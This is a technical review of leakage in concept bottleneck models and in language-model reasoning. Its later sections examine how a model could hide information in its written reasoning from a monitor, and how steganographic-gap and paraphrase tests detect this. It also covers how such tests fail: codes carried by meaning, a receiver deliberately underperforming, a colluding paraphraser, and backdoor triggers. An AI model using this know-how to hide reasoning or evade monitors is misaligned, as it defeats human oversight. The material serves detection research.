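To test the hypothesis, he treated 22 neurons in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary image network as if they were concept readings. He trained the network with L_int but without any penalty for predicting the concepts wrongly. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its uncorrected neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This supports the hypothesis, although a non-leaking CBM reached 93.9%, so the neurons had only partly learned the concepts.

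His main example is the hybrid bird model described earlier, which has 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled numbers, called free units. Trained with L_int, it reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for the independent model, and its concept predictions were almost as good, with an AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. Corrections raised its accuracy, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 attributes corrected. The free units must therefore have kept contributing information that the attributes lacked.

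Without L_int, the same design hardly benefited from corrections, even though it also kept its concepts and free units separate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that benign leakage can't guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the head. But he considers benign leakage necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable when the concepts are incomplete.

His other results support the view that separation matters. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, soft CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than the independent model before correction, but their accuracy fell when he began to correct them. These models have no free units, so each correction overwrites a number that also carries leaked information. With all 112 bird attributes, every leaky design improved under correction, including those that had not improved with 22. An incomplete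 set of attributes therefore seems to be a large part of why leaky models fail this test.

The bird results may overstate how much a person could help. Espinosa Zarlenga used the version of the data in which every bird of a species has the same attributes, so a correction can supply a fact about the species that isn't visible in the photograph. A person could make that correction only if they already knew the species.

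### When a correct intervention does harm

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, showed that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average label loss after correcting the concepts in S, and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse.

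Their Theorem 1 states that this harm can be arbitrarily large while localisation holds exactly and sufficiency nearly holds. The proof constructs an example. Let C be a known concept and U a missing one, both fair coins, and let the label be the number Y = C + 10U, which can be 0, 1, 10 or 11. The encoder misreads C 1% of the time. A free unit carries Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 when the reading and U differ. The head recovers U by computing Ĉ XOR Z, then predicts

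Ĉ + 10 · (Ĉ XOR Z).

Suppose that C = 0 and U = 1, so the label is 10, but the encoder reads the concept as 1. Z is then 0. The head computes 1 XOR 0 = 1, the correct value of U, and predicts 11, so the misread concept causes an error of only 1.

A user corrects the concept to 0. Z stays at 0 because the correction changes only the concept, so the head computes 0 XOR 0 = 0 and predicts 0. The error grows from 1 to 10, and the squared error averaged over all inputs rises from 0.01 to 1. The free unit was useful only in combination with the encoder's original concept value, including its mistakes, and the correction replaced that value.

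Localisation holds exactly in this example, because the reading contributes one bit about the label once Z is known, as the true concept should. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the free unit carries 0.92 of the 1 bit that the concept lacks, and it gets arbitrarily close to exact as misreadings become rarer. If the 10 in the label is replaced by a larger number b and the misreading rate is p, the harm is (b² − 1) · p, which grows without limit as b increases.

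The harm can be arbitrarily large only in absolute terms. A larger b also spreads the labels further apart, and as a share of the label's variance the harm is always less than 4p, so it shrinks to zero as misreadings become rarer. The head is wrong on the same 1% of inputs before and after correction, so its accuracy doesn't change. Still, the theorem shows that a correction can fail in every case where it was needed.

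A simpler system shows the same thing while meeting both conditions exactly. One free unit carries U, and another carries a signal that is 1 whenever the encoder has misread C. The head reverses the reading when the signal is 1, so its answer is always right. The free units supply everything the concept lacks, and the reading contributes its full bit. But whenever a user corrects a misread concept, the head reverses the correction and its answer changes from right to wrong.

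These examples show that sufficiency and localisation are not enough to make leakage benign. They are a weaker objection to L_int as a training method. A free unit that simply carried U would allow the same ordinary loss as the unit in the theorem and zero loss after correction, so training with L_int should favour the unit that carries U.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int, like the intervention score, covers only full correction, so it misses the harm that partial correction can do even when full correction is safe.

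Suppose the label is 1 when two binary concepts match, and on some images the encoder misreads both. The two wrong readings match exactly when the true concepts do, so the head still gets the label right. Correcting one concept makes the answer wrong, and correcting both makes it right again. No information about the label leaks here, because the concepts determine the label and the head uses the readings as intended. So if a partial correction makes predictions worse, that is a reason to distrust the correction, but not by itself evidence of leakage. Verghese and colleagues similarly note that changing one of several related concepts can give the head a combination absent from its training data, even when the concept set is complete.

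Their remedy is to require that correcting one more concept never makes things worse. The monotonic objective penalises each increase:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

Here ℓ(S) is the label loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Checking every possible step would take too long, so each training batch uses five steps sampled at random. Using more steps brought little benefit.

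The penalty can adjust the head and the free units but can't directly adjust the concept predictions. Without this restriction, training could reduce the penalty by distorting the concept predictions to suit the corrections. Verghese and colleagues compared training with and without the restriction and found that it prevented a significant rise in concept errors.

They first tested both objectives on 10,500 small models trained on artificial data. Each model had five known concepts, and the label also depended on between 2 and 15 unknown ones. With so few known concepts, they could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which a user might make them. Without either objective, in 84% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its level with no correction. L_int made full correction beneficial but left some partial corrections harmful. Adding L_mono reduced the largest harm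 from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm from full correction.

When the label depended more on unknown concepts, full correction did more harm and more of the orders of correction were harmful. But the largest harm from partial correction didn't increase, so the link between incompleteness and harm is weaker in these data than a general claim would suggest.

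The bird experiment used 80 sets of 50 attributes, models with 32 free units, and 512 random correction orders. The attributes came from individual photographs and not from the species. Averaged over the 80 sets, the results were:

- With ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the label loss by 0.0198 nats.
- With L_int, full correction lowered the loss by 0.0019, but the worst partial correction still raised it by 0.0054, and 91.2% of the orders included some harm.
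- With both objectives, the worst partial correction raised the loss by 0.0004, and 51.4% of the orders included some harm.

L_mono gives a clear and consistent improvement across the sets, but the harm it removed was small. An increase of 0.0054 nats in loss lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct species by about half a percent. The share of harmful orders also overstates the problem, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if any correction in it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001, with no allowance for sampling error. Correcting an unimportant attribute can raise or lower the average loss very slightly, and a slight rise is enough to exceed that threshold.

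However, these are averages over 2,374 test photographs. A correction with almost no average effect may still seriously harm the prediction for one bird, or for one patient in a medical system. Users also choose which concepts to correct, and the order they choose may work better or worse than a random one. Verghese and colleagues list this mismatch among their limitations.

With L_int, supplying the true values of all 50 attributes raised the typical probability of the correct species by only about 0.2%, probably because the free units already carried most of what the attributes could add. This small benefit matters as much as the small harm, because a head that ignored its concepts would have no intervention harm and an L_mono of zero. Low harm shows that corrections are safe on average, but a correctable model also needs to improve when its mistakes are corrected, which these bird models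 barely did.

The training objectives had little effect on label accuracy, which was 77.9% with ordinary training, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both L_int and L_mono. They made concept predictions slightly less accurate. Mean squared error was 0.141 with ordinary training, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

Together, the two papers make a good case that leakage and correctability can coexist. Espinosa Zarlenga showed that models with large leaks can improve when corrected, given suitable training and a separate place to put the extra information. The later work showed that neither those conditions nor L_int guarantees improvement under the partial corrections people are likely to make, and that training on partial corrections reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

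### Can a reader reconstruct the decision?

A model can respond correctly to every correction and still base much of its decision on information that the user can't see. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear heads of a hybrid model and an independent one, listing the five inputs with the largest weights in each for every bird species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, which was not a statistically significant difference. A hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

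The hybrid head had 522 inputs, and five picked at random would share an average of only about 0.05 inputs with any given list of five. The overlap is therefore strong evidence that L_int leads the head to use the same concepts for the same species. It doesn't show how much of the decision those concepts account for, because many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones.

Suppose a species' score depends on five concepts with weights of 2 and 500 free units with weights of 0.2, all varying independently. The concepts vary between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of at most 0.25, and together they contribute at most 5 to the variance of the score. The free units each have a variance of 1 and together contribute 20. They therefore account for at least 80% of the score's variance, although none of them has one of the five largest weights.

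The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how much remains hidden. If the independent model's 47.6% is about the best anyone can do from the displayed concept scores, then at least a quarter of the hybrid model's decisions cannot be reconstructed from its concepts. The hybrid model is right 73.3% of the time, so a reader who could predict its answers on more than about 74% of the photographs could copy those answers and beat the 47.6% limit. The true share could be lower, because a head trained directly on the displayed scores might do better than 47.6%, or higher, because a reader may not come close to the limit.

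Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete concept set has this limitation, and that even a non-leaky one can't fully explain its predictions. However, a hard model's concepts do fully explain its predictions, because the head receives nothing else. If the model has too few concepts, they can't explain why a bird belongs to one species rather than another, but a user can still follow the reasoning to a wrong answer and see which distinction was missing. The hybrid model's answers are more accurate, but the user sees only some of the reasons for them.

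He is more convincing when he says that partial explanations are still useful, and that many people would accept them in return for 26 points of accuracy. How useful they are depends on how much they leave out, which neither paper measures directly. To measure this by resampling, an evaluator could swap the 500 free units between birds with the same 22 attributes, keep each bird's own concept readings, and count how often the predicted species changes. A change for 5% of birds would mean that the displayed concepts determine nearly all of the predictions, while a change for 60% would mean that most predictions depend on the free units, however well the model responds to corrections.

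## How is leakage through written reasoning measured?

Most of the methods described so far compare readings with true concept values, but written reasoning doesn't come with a list of such values. The intended content is what an ordinary reader would take from the words. Grouping examples by intended content doesn't help either, because two texts almost never mean exactly the same thing.

Counting possible messages gives an upper limit on leakage that is too high to be useful. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to about 16,600 bits, while a choice between four answers takes 2 bits. The model can also still see the question when it answers, so the text is not a strict bottleneck and the model may not need it at all.

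Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The usual way to detect it is to compare suspect messages with messages known to be innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for written reasoning, because an evaluator can't collect innocent texts without already knowing which texts hide something. They therefore compare readers instead of texts.

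### The steganographic gap

The comparison uses two readers, a receiver and a sentinel. The receiver is the one the text is meant for, which for written reasoning is usually the model that wrote it. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and the evaluator compares how much the text helps each.

To measure the help, Anwar and colleagues extend usable information from log loss to any score. Let X be what a reader sees apart from the text, Z the text, Y the correct answer and V the family of available readers. A utility function u gives a score to each response, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The best average scores without and with the text are

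U_V(Y|X) = max over d in V of the average of u(Y, d[X]),

U_V(Y|X,Z) = max over d in V of the average of u(Y, d[X,Z]).

Generalised usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X).

If u is the log-probability of the correct answer, this is ordinary usable information. Writing I_rec for the receiver's gain and I_sen for the sentinel's, the steganographic gap and its normalised form are

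Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose both readers get 50% of questions right without the text. With it, the receiver gets 80% and the sentinel 62%. The gains are 30 and 12 points, so the gap is 18 points and the normalised gap is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the receiver's benefit from the text is unavailable to the sentinel. An evaluator should report both the gap and the normalised gap, because gains of 2 points and 1 point give a normalised gap of 0.5 even though a 1-point difference may be chance.

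If the receiver differs from the sentinel only in knowing the code, the true gap can't be negative, since the receiver could always read the text as the sentinel does. A negative estimate therefore means that the two differ in some other way, or that the receiver is performing below its ability.

### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they planted themselves. In the first experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for school mathematics, harder multiple-choice questions and a coin-flip tracking task. The receiver was given the original text, and the sentinel was given a copy with some of the words in cipher. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. The gap is guaranteed to be 0 with no cipher because the same model is then reading the same text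 in both roles. When a smaller model was the sentinel, the gap was negative with few words in cipher, because the weaker model benefited more from reasoning it could read.

A second experiment used models that had learned private words for the coin-flip task. The model with the larger private vocabulary gained 52 points from its own texts. A sentinel that knew none of the private words gained only about 4 points from them, a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that knew half of them gained 37 points, a gap of 0.29. When the receiver was a model with the smaller vocabulary and the sentinel knew none of it, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two private words in both of the last two cases, so the number of unknown words doesn't predict the gap. The gap depends on how much the sentinel can work out from the rest of the text.

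When the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer about the text, it also worked out the private words more often, and the gap shrank. Reports of the gap should therefore include how much reasoning the sentinel was allowed.

For a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples to reason in cipher about programming problems. The readers had to recover an input value that the reasoning described. The gap grew with the amount of training for every sentinel, but it was larger for sentinels based on GPT-5 than for sentinels based on GPT-4.1. They suggest that models from the same family as the writer can partly decode its text, or that the newer models have stricter safeguards. If the newer models were refusing to engage with the text, part of their gap reflects refusal rather than an inability to read it.

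The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of sentinel. In one test, the cipher changed the words but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero for predicting the answer to a mathematics problem, because the numbers were enough. It was much larger for detecting whether the same text mentioned being under evaluation.

### What a zero or negative gap can mean

In the last experiment, an applicant's nationality determined whether a loan was approved. The researchers trained a model to write summaries that conveyed this through their tone without naming the nationality. Both the trained model and the untrained sentinel predicted the decision from the summary with 88% accuracy. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the information is encoded openly enough for any capable reader to find, so it isn't steganographic by their definition.

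The normalised gap was −1.00. Since the receiver gained 11 points, the sentinel must have gained about 22. Both reached 88% with the summary, so their gains differed because their accuracies without it differed, at about 77% for the receiver and 66% for the sentinel. If those starting accuracies were reversed, the gap would be +11 points and the normalised gap would be 0.5, although both readers would still reach 88%. Evaluators should therefore report all four accuracies alongside the gap.

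The researchers also asked both models to predict the applicant's nationality, and the summary didn't improve either model's predictions. But nationality determined the decision, so a summary that helps predict the decision must also contain information about nationality that neither model used.

These results also show how the gap differs from leakage as defined for concept models. A tone that reveals the decision goes beyond the facts stated in the summary, but the gap excludes it if the sentinel can also detect it. A person reading only for the facts might miss it. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers, or models that approximate them, as the sentinel when the aim is to make reasoning understandable to people.

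### Limits of the gap

A sentinel that is less able than the receiver can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give the example of guessing a fair coin flip from a number equal to the result, 0 or 1, plus random noise. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the number exceeds 0.5 is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. This 19-point gap appears even though the number contains no code. They recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities, because a gap that persists with capable sentinels is stronger evidence of hidden content.

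In practice, measuring the gap accurately also requires getting the best performance from both readers. Underestimating the sentinel's ability makes the measured gap too large, and underestimating the receiver's makes it too small. A receiver that deliberately underperforms would therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

Two theorems in the paper show that a message can hide information even when the measured gap is zero. In the first, the message is useful only in combination with some fact about the situation, so the gap is zero if the test leaves out that fact but can be positive if the test includes it. The second shows that for any finite list of tasks, some message has a zero gap on every listed task and a positive gap on another. Adding tasks can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected, so a varied set of tasks is better than a single task, but no finite set detects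 every message that hides information.

The gap also doesn't capture hidden information that doesn't help with the task, such as a watermark identifying the company that made the model. But a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the answer. The gap therefore measures how useful the hidden information is for the task rather than how many bits it contains.

### Paraphrase tests

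If a model hides information in its wording, rewriting the text with the same meaning should destroy that information. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reported a test of this kind in 2025:

1. The company collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. The company trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the originals, and separately on the paraphrases.
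4. It compared the two resulting models on 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

Their accuracy was very close. Models trained to answer after an empty reasoning section, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. The text therefore did more than allow extra computation, and its exact wording didn't seem to matter much. Anwar and colleagues note that Anthropic has since used the same method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

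With 1,500 problems and an accuracy of 80%, for instance, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The paraphrases may also have removed only part of any hidden information. If they removed a fifth of its benefit, a 1-point drop could reflect a total benefit of 5 points. The result is good evidence that this model's performance on math problems didn't depend heavily on details of wording that paraphrasing changes, but much weaker evidence about small effects or information that survives paraphrasing.

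An evaluator can also paraphrase each passage as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the new wording. This tests the model directly, but the interruptions can lower its accuracy. In an exploratory check, Anthropic found that asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks reduced accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

How often the reasoning is paraphrased also matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a model could reason in hidden form between paraphrases and then state the result in plain words. The paraphrase would remove the hidden steps but preserve the result. The paper also warns that a weak paraphraser may miss something important, while a copy of the model under test may cooperate with that model.

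### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden information. They hid information in loan summaries using six codes, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning, and trained a model to write and read each code. The hidden information determined the loan decision, so every trained reader predicted the decision with 100% accuracy before paraphrasing. A reader using only the applicant's finances could reach about 70%.

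One paraphraser followed instructions adapted from Anthropic's test, and a second followed instructions to change the text much more. The table gives the trained reader's accuracy after each kind of paraphrasing, and the gap between the trained reader and a sentinel trained only on ordinary summaries.

| Code | Accuracy, light / heavy paraphrase | Gap in points, original / light / heavy |
|---|---|---|
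| Formatting 1 | 100% / 61% | 52 / 51 / 13 |
| Formatting 2 | 96% / 74% | 34 / 29 / 8 |
| Wording 1 | 84% / 38% | 28 / 12 / −32 |
| Wording 2 | 50% / 52% | 27 / −23 / −21 |
| Meaning 1 | 100% / 95% | 48 / 47 / 42 |
| Meaning 2 | 100% / 100% | 28 / 29 / 30 |

Light paraphrasing reduced accuracy to chance for only one code. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the codes carried by the meaning, and a faithful paraphrase can't be expected to, because it has to preserve the meaning. In a test like Anthropic's, a model trained on such paraphrases could learn the surviving code and score as well as one trained on the originals, just as it would if there were no code. The scores could also match because neither model learned the code.

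A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing can damage the facts in a summary as well as remove a code. A language model compared 600 summaries with their heavy paraphrases and judged that 16% of the paraphrases had lost or changed relevant content. In one example, annual expenses became monthly expenses but the figure stayed the same. On ordinary summaries with no code, heavy paraphrasing reduced the sentinel's accuracy from 67% to 59% on loans that should be rejected.

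The gap detected all six codes in the original summaries, but its size can reflect more than hidden information. For the first formatting code, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the style of the summaries was unfamiliar. When it was asked to first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 points. For the first meaning code, the summaries also contained invented problems that misled the sentinel, so the gap reflects both hidden information and misinformation.

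A code can still be present after paraphrasing even if the gap is negative. For the first wording code, the trained reader was right only 38% of the time after heavy paraphrasing, well below chance. Reversing all its answers would make them right 62% of the time, so the paraphrases still carried information about the decision.

These codes were planted, and codes that arise in ordinary training may be easier to disrupt. The experiment shows that paraphrase tests can fail, but not how often. An evaluator can test a paraphraser on texts with a known code to see whether it removes the code, and on texts without one to see how much damage it does.

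The gap can also help train a better paraphraser. For the coin-flip task, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for reducing the gap while leaving the receiver's answers unchanged. Its paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by helping the sentinel understand the text, whereas those of a paraphraser trained without the gap reward did not.

### New information or a restated answer?

A text can help a reader by stating the answer. If it ends with "so the answer is 12", both the receiver and the sentinel can copy the 12, so the gap is zero whatever the earlier steps contain. Researchers who evaluate rationales (written explanations of an answer) encountered this problem before reasoning models existed and call it label leakage. It makes a rationale look more informative than it is, but unlike leakage in the sense used here, it involves nothing hidden.

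*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) measured the quality of a rationale as a model's accuracy when given the question and the rationale, minus its accuracy when given only the question. A rationale that only restated the correct answer would get the highest possible score.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), or LAS, separates explanations that give away the answer from those that don't. It trains a simulator to predict another model's answers. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The measure then averages the gain in accuracy within each group and gives the groups equal weight:

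LAS = ½ (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with the others).

Suppose 80 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 50 points, while 20 don't and raise it by 10. The ordinary average is 42 points, and LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is 30. The leaking explanations still contribute 25 of those 30 points, and the other 5 depend on only 20 examples. The grouping is also crude, because a careful derivation that leads to the answer counts as leaking. According to the paper, leaking doesn't make an explanation bad.

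Like the probes with a concept baseline, *REV* (2022) uses conditional usable information, here to measure what a rationale adds to a baseline text that contains the question and answer but no explanation. *RORA* (2024) objects that the baseline already gives away the answer, so almost no uncertainty is left to remove. For example, if a reader assigns the correct answer a probability of 98% after seeing the baseline, even a perfect rationale can add only 0.03 bits. *RORA* instead identifies the parts of a rationale that give away the answer and trains the evaluating model to disregard them. Separating these parts from the explanation is difficult for any method, because the last step of a good derivation both explains the answer and reveals it.

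Later measures still differ in how they treat reasoning that merely restates the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information to measure how much reasoning supports an answer. Reasoning that raises an answer's probability from 25% to 95% adds 1.9 bits, but a restatement that raised it as much would get the same score. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which evaluates explanations of images, uses a language model to list everything in an explanation that doesn't merely repeat the claim, and counts the explanation as informative if the list has at least one item. This excludes pure restatement, but a single irrelevant detail is enough to pass, so the paper separately checks whether the explanation matches the image.

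### Measuring the text before the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how early the correct answer appears in a model's written reasoning. It calls a text answer-first if the answer appears within the first 20%. The paper compares models trained on reasoning that another model wrote either with or without seeing the answer. When the trained models worked on new mathematics problems, about 36% of their texts were answer-first if the training reasoning had been written without seeing the answer, compared with 45% to 49% if it had been written after seeing it.

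The difference suggests that the models learned to state an answer early and argue towards it. But even the 36% can't all be cases of working backwards from a given answer, because the models had to solve these problems themselves. Some may have guessed correctly at once, and small numbers can also appear by coincidence.

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds the first passage that states the complete answer. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program searches for the number. For other tasks, a language model looks for an explicit statement of the answer and is instructed not to solve the problem or combine clues from different passages. For logic puzzles, a second check records when each part of the solution first appears, because a text may contain nearly the whole solution before it states the complete answer.

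An evaluator who knows where the answer appears can measure the value of the reasoning before it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 larger models. Their main score for each larger model is the small models' average accuracy across all the portions. They also calculated the score using only the portions that came before the answer. This ranked the larger models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84, so early answers explain little of the ranking.

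GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came 11th on how much its reasoning helped the small models. Accuracy had a weak negative correlation with this helpfulness score (−0.39), though there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. A text may score low just because it skips steps that a small model can't fill in, so a low score doesn't show that information is hidden.

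These experiments measure only an outside reader's benefit, which is one of the two quantities compared in the steganographic gap. An evaluator could combine the two methods by cutting each text just before the answer and giving the same portion to the writer and to a sentinel of similar ability. Suppose the full text raises accuracy by 30 points for both, but the shortened text raises it by 25 points for the writer and 8 for the sentinel. The gap is zero on the full text and 17 points on the shortened one, which would justify a closer look at the steps before the answer.

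Both methods need the original reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their providers give outside users only summaries of the reasoning.

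## How little leakage is little enough to trust an interface?

After measuring leakage, someone has to decide whether it is small enough. Zero leakage is rarely achievable. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, soft and logit models kept some leakage however heavily training weighted the concepts, and hard models can leak through their mistakes. An acceptable level therefore has to come either from an authority or from an estimate of the harm a leak could do.

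### Published criteria

The papers that introduced leakage scores for concept models use the scores to compare models. They don't set a passing score, and no later preprint seems to have set one. A designer in a regulated field such as medicine has to check separately whether laws or technical standards do.

The nearest thing to a rule is the Leakage Criterion, which Parisini and colleagues used to compare design choices. Under this criterion, one model is leakier than another if its CTL or ICL is clearly higher and its other score isn't clearly lower.

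The criterion only ranks models, so the better of two may still leak badly. With enough training runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that a difference is large. The ranking also may not be transitive. Suppose A has a clearly higher CTL than B and a slightly lower ICL, and B compares with C in the same way. A then counts as leakier than B, and B as leakier than C, but the two small differences in ICL may add up to a significant one, in which case the criterion can't rank A against C.

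Parisini and colleagues' design guidelines come closer to an accept-or-reject decision, but it concerns the concepts rather than the leakage. If no head, however complex, predicts the label well enough from the true concepts, and no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with that dataset. They also warn against models that rely too much on extra unlabelled channels, but they don't give a threshold.

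Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed conditions for benign leakage leave a similar gap, because they require pairs of quantities to be approximately equal but set no tolerance. A small tolerance wouldn't be enough, because Verghese and colleagues' theorem allows harmful corrections at any positive tolerance.

### From tolerated harm to a limit on leakage

A designer can instead base the limit on the harm leakage could do. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 X-rays a year, and leakage adds some correct answers that the true concepts can't account for. Those answers depend on something the radiologist can't see, which may stop working without warning. If the clinic will accept at most 100 of them a year, the limit is one percentage point of accuracy.

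Pinsker's inequality, named after the mathematician Mark Pinsker, converts that into a limit on leakage. Someone who knows the true concepts assigns each label a probability, and revises it after seeing the readings. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the revised and original probabilities, in nats, the inequality states that no outcome's probability can have changed by more than √(D/2). The average of D over all cases is I(Y;Ĉ|C). The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so

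accuracy that Ĉ adds beyond C ≤ √(I(Y;Ĉ|C) / 2).

Leakage of 0.0002 nats or less limits the gain to at most one percentage point. More generally, if the best and worst outcomes of a decision differ in cost by L, the readings can lower the expected cost by at most L times the square root of half the leakage in nats.

The limit is strict, but in general no looser one would work. If the label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the concepts, and the readings predict it correctly 51% of the time, the leakage is almost exactly 0.0002 nats and the gain is one point. The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues is also close to the limit. A 19-point gain requires at least 0.074 nats, and the formula allows 19.2 points for that amount.

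A leak above the limit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because the leak may add nothing to accuracy. Suppose the concepts always make one label 90% likely, and adding the readings changes this to 95% in half the cases and 85% in the rest. The best guess never changes, so accuracy stays at 90%, although the leakage is 0.0145 nats, or 72 times the limit.

The limit also doesn't restrict how many decisions depend on the leak. In the coin-flip example, a head that follows the hidden clue bases every answer on it, yet gains only a point. This can happen in practice whenever the concepts leave two labels about equally likely and a faint clue breaks the tie. The head may also use a detail unrelated to the label, such as the make of the scanner, in which case I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero.

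### What it costs to verify the limit

The two-classifier method estimates leakage as an average difference in log loss. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats from case to case, the 95% margin with n test cases is 1.96 × 0.1 / √n. A margin of 0.0002 nats requires about 960,000 test cases.

| Accuracy the leak may add | Limit on leakage | Test cases for a margin that small |
|---|---|---|
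| 10 points | 0.02 nats | about 100 |
| 5 points | 0.005 nats | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | 0.0008 nats | about 60,000 |
| 1 point | 0.0002 nats | about 960,000 |

Halving the tolerated gain cuts the limit to a quarter, because the limit depends on the square of the gain. The number of cases needed depends on the inverse square of the limit, so it rises by a factor of 16.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the leak were 0.0002 nats and evenly spread, two perfect classifiers would differ by only about 0.02 nats, and 38,000 cases would be enough. Training errors make real classifiers differ more and can easily push the standard deviation above 0.1 nats. They also bias the estimate. As a rule of thumb, fitting d extra parameters to n training examples adds d/(2n) nats to the expected loss. A logistic regression with 112 extra readings would need about 280,000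 training examples to bring this below 0.0002 nats. With fewer examples, the leakage would look smaller than it is.

Measuring the accuracy gain directly takes far fewer test cases. If the concept-only and combined classifiers disagree on 5% of cases, about 1,900 test cases give a margin of error of one percentage point. But the result applies only to those classifiers and that use of the readings, whereas a true limit on information applies to every reader and every decision about the label.

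Hard interfaces allow a guarantee that is easier to obtain and holds for any head that reads the interface. When every concept is read correctly, the head receives exactly the true concepts, so it can do no better than a head given those concepts directly. Its accuracy can therefore exceed that of the best concept-only predictor by at most the share of cases in which at least one concept is misread. If an evaluator checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no misread concept, that share is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result is realistic for a few easy concepts. For the 112 bird attributes, whose error rate averages over 3%, most images probably have at least one misread concept, so the guarantee rules out little leakage.

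### Rare signals

All these limits apply to averages, which can hide a leak that matters only in rare cases. Parisini and colleagues cite recent work showing that leakage can help attackers plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a small mark, the readings encode the mark perfectly, and the head approves any case that has it. The leak averages only about 0.0015 bits per case, the entropy of an event with probability 0.0001. If the readings also encoded a 20-bit patient number whenever the mark appeared, the average would still be only about 0.0035 bits.

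The table compares this signal with a faint one with the same average. The one-guess measure is Smith's min-entropy leakage, introduced earlier. The worst case is the largest factor by which any reading can raise the probability of something, expressed in bits.

| | Rare, certain signal | Frequent, faint signal |
|---|---|---|
| What the readings reveal | A 1-in-10,000 event, always correctly | A fair coin flip, correctly 52.3% of the time |
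| Average | 0.0015 bits | 0.0015 bits |
| One guess | 0.00014 bits | 0.064 bits |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.01 points | 2.3 points |
| Worst case | 13.3 bits | 0.064 bits |

The one-guess measure does worse than the average on the rare signal. Someone who always guesses "no mark" is already right 99.99% of the time, so the signal can hardly improve on that. The measure works well for values that are about equally common, such as patient identities, but poorly for rare events.

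None of the measures includes the cost of a mistake. If each false approval costs $1 million, the rare signal costs an average of $100 per case. A one-point loss of accuracy on routine cases costs $10 per case if each mistake costs $1,000. Pinsker's inequality doesn't help much with a $1 million outcome. It guarantees an average cost below $10 only if leakage is at most 0.0000000002 nats, which no test could verify.

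The worst-case measure reveals the rare signal, but only if the test set contains it. A random test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no marked image, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 images. Testing with chosen triggers can help, but only with triggers that someone thinks to try.

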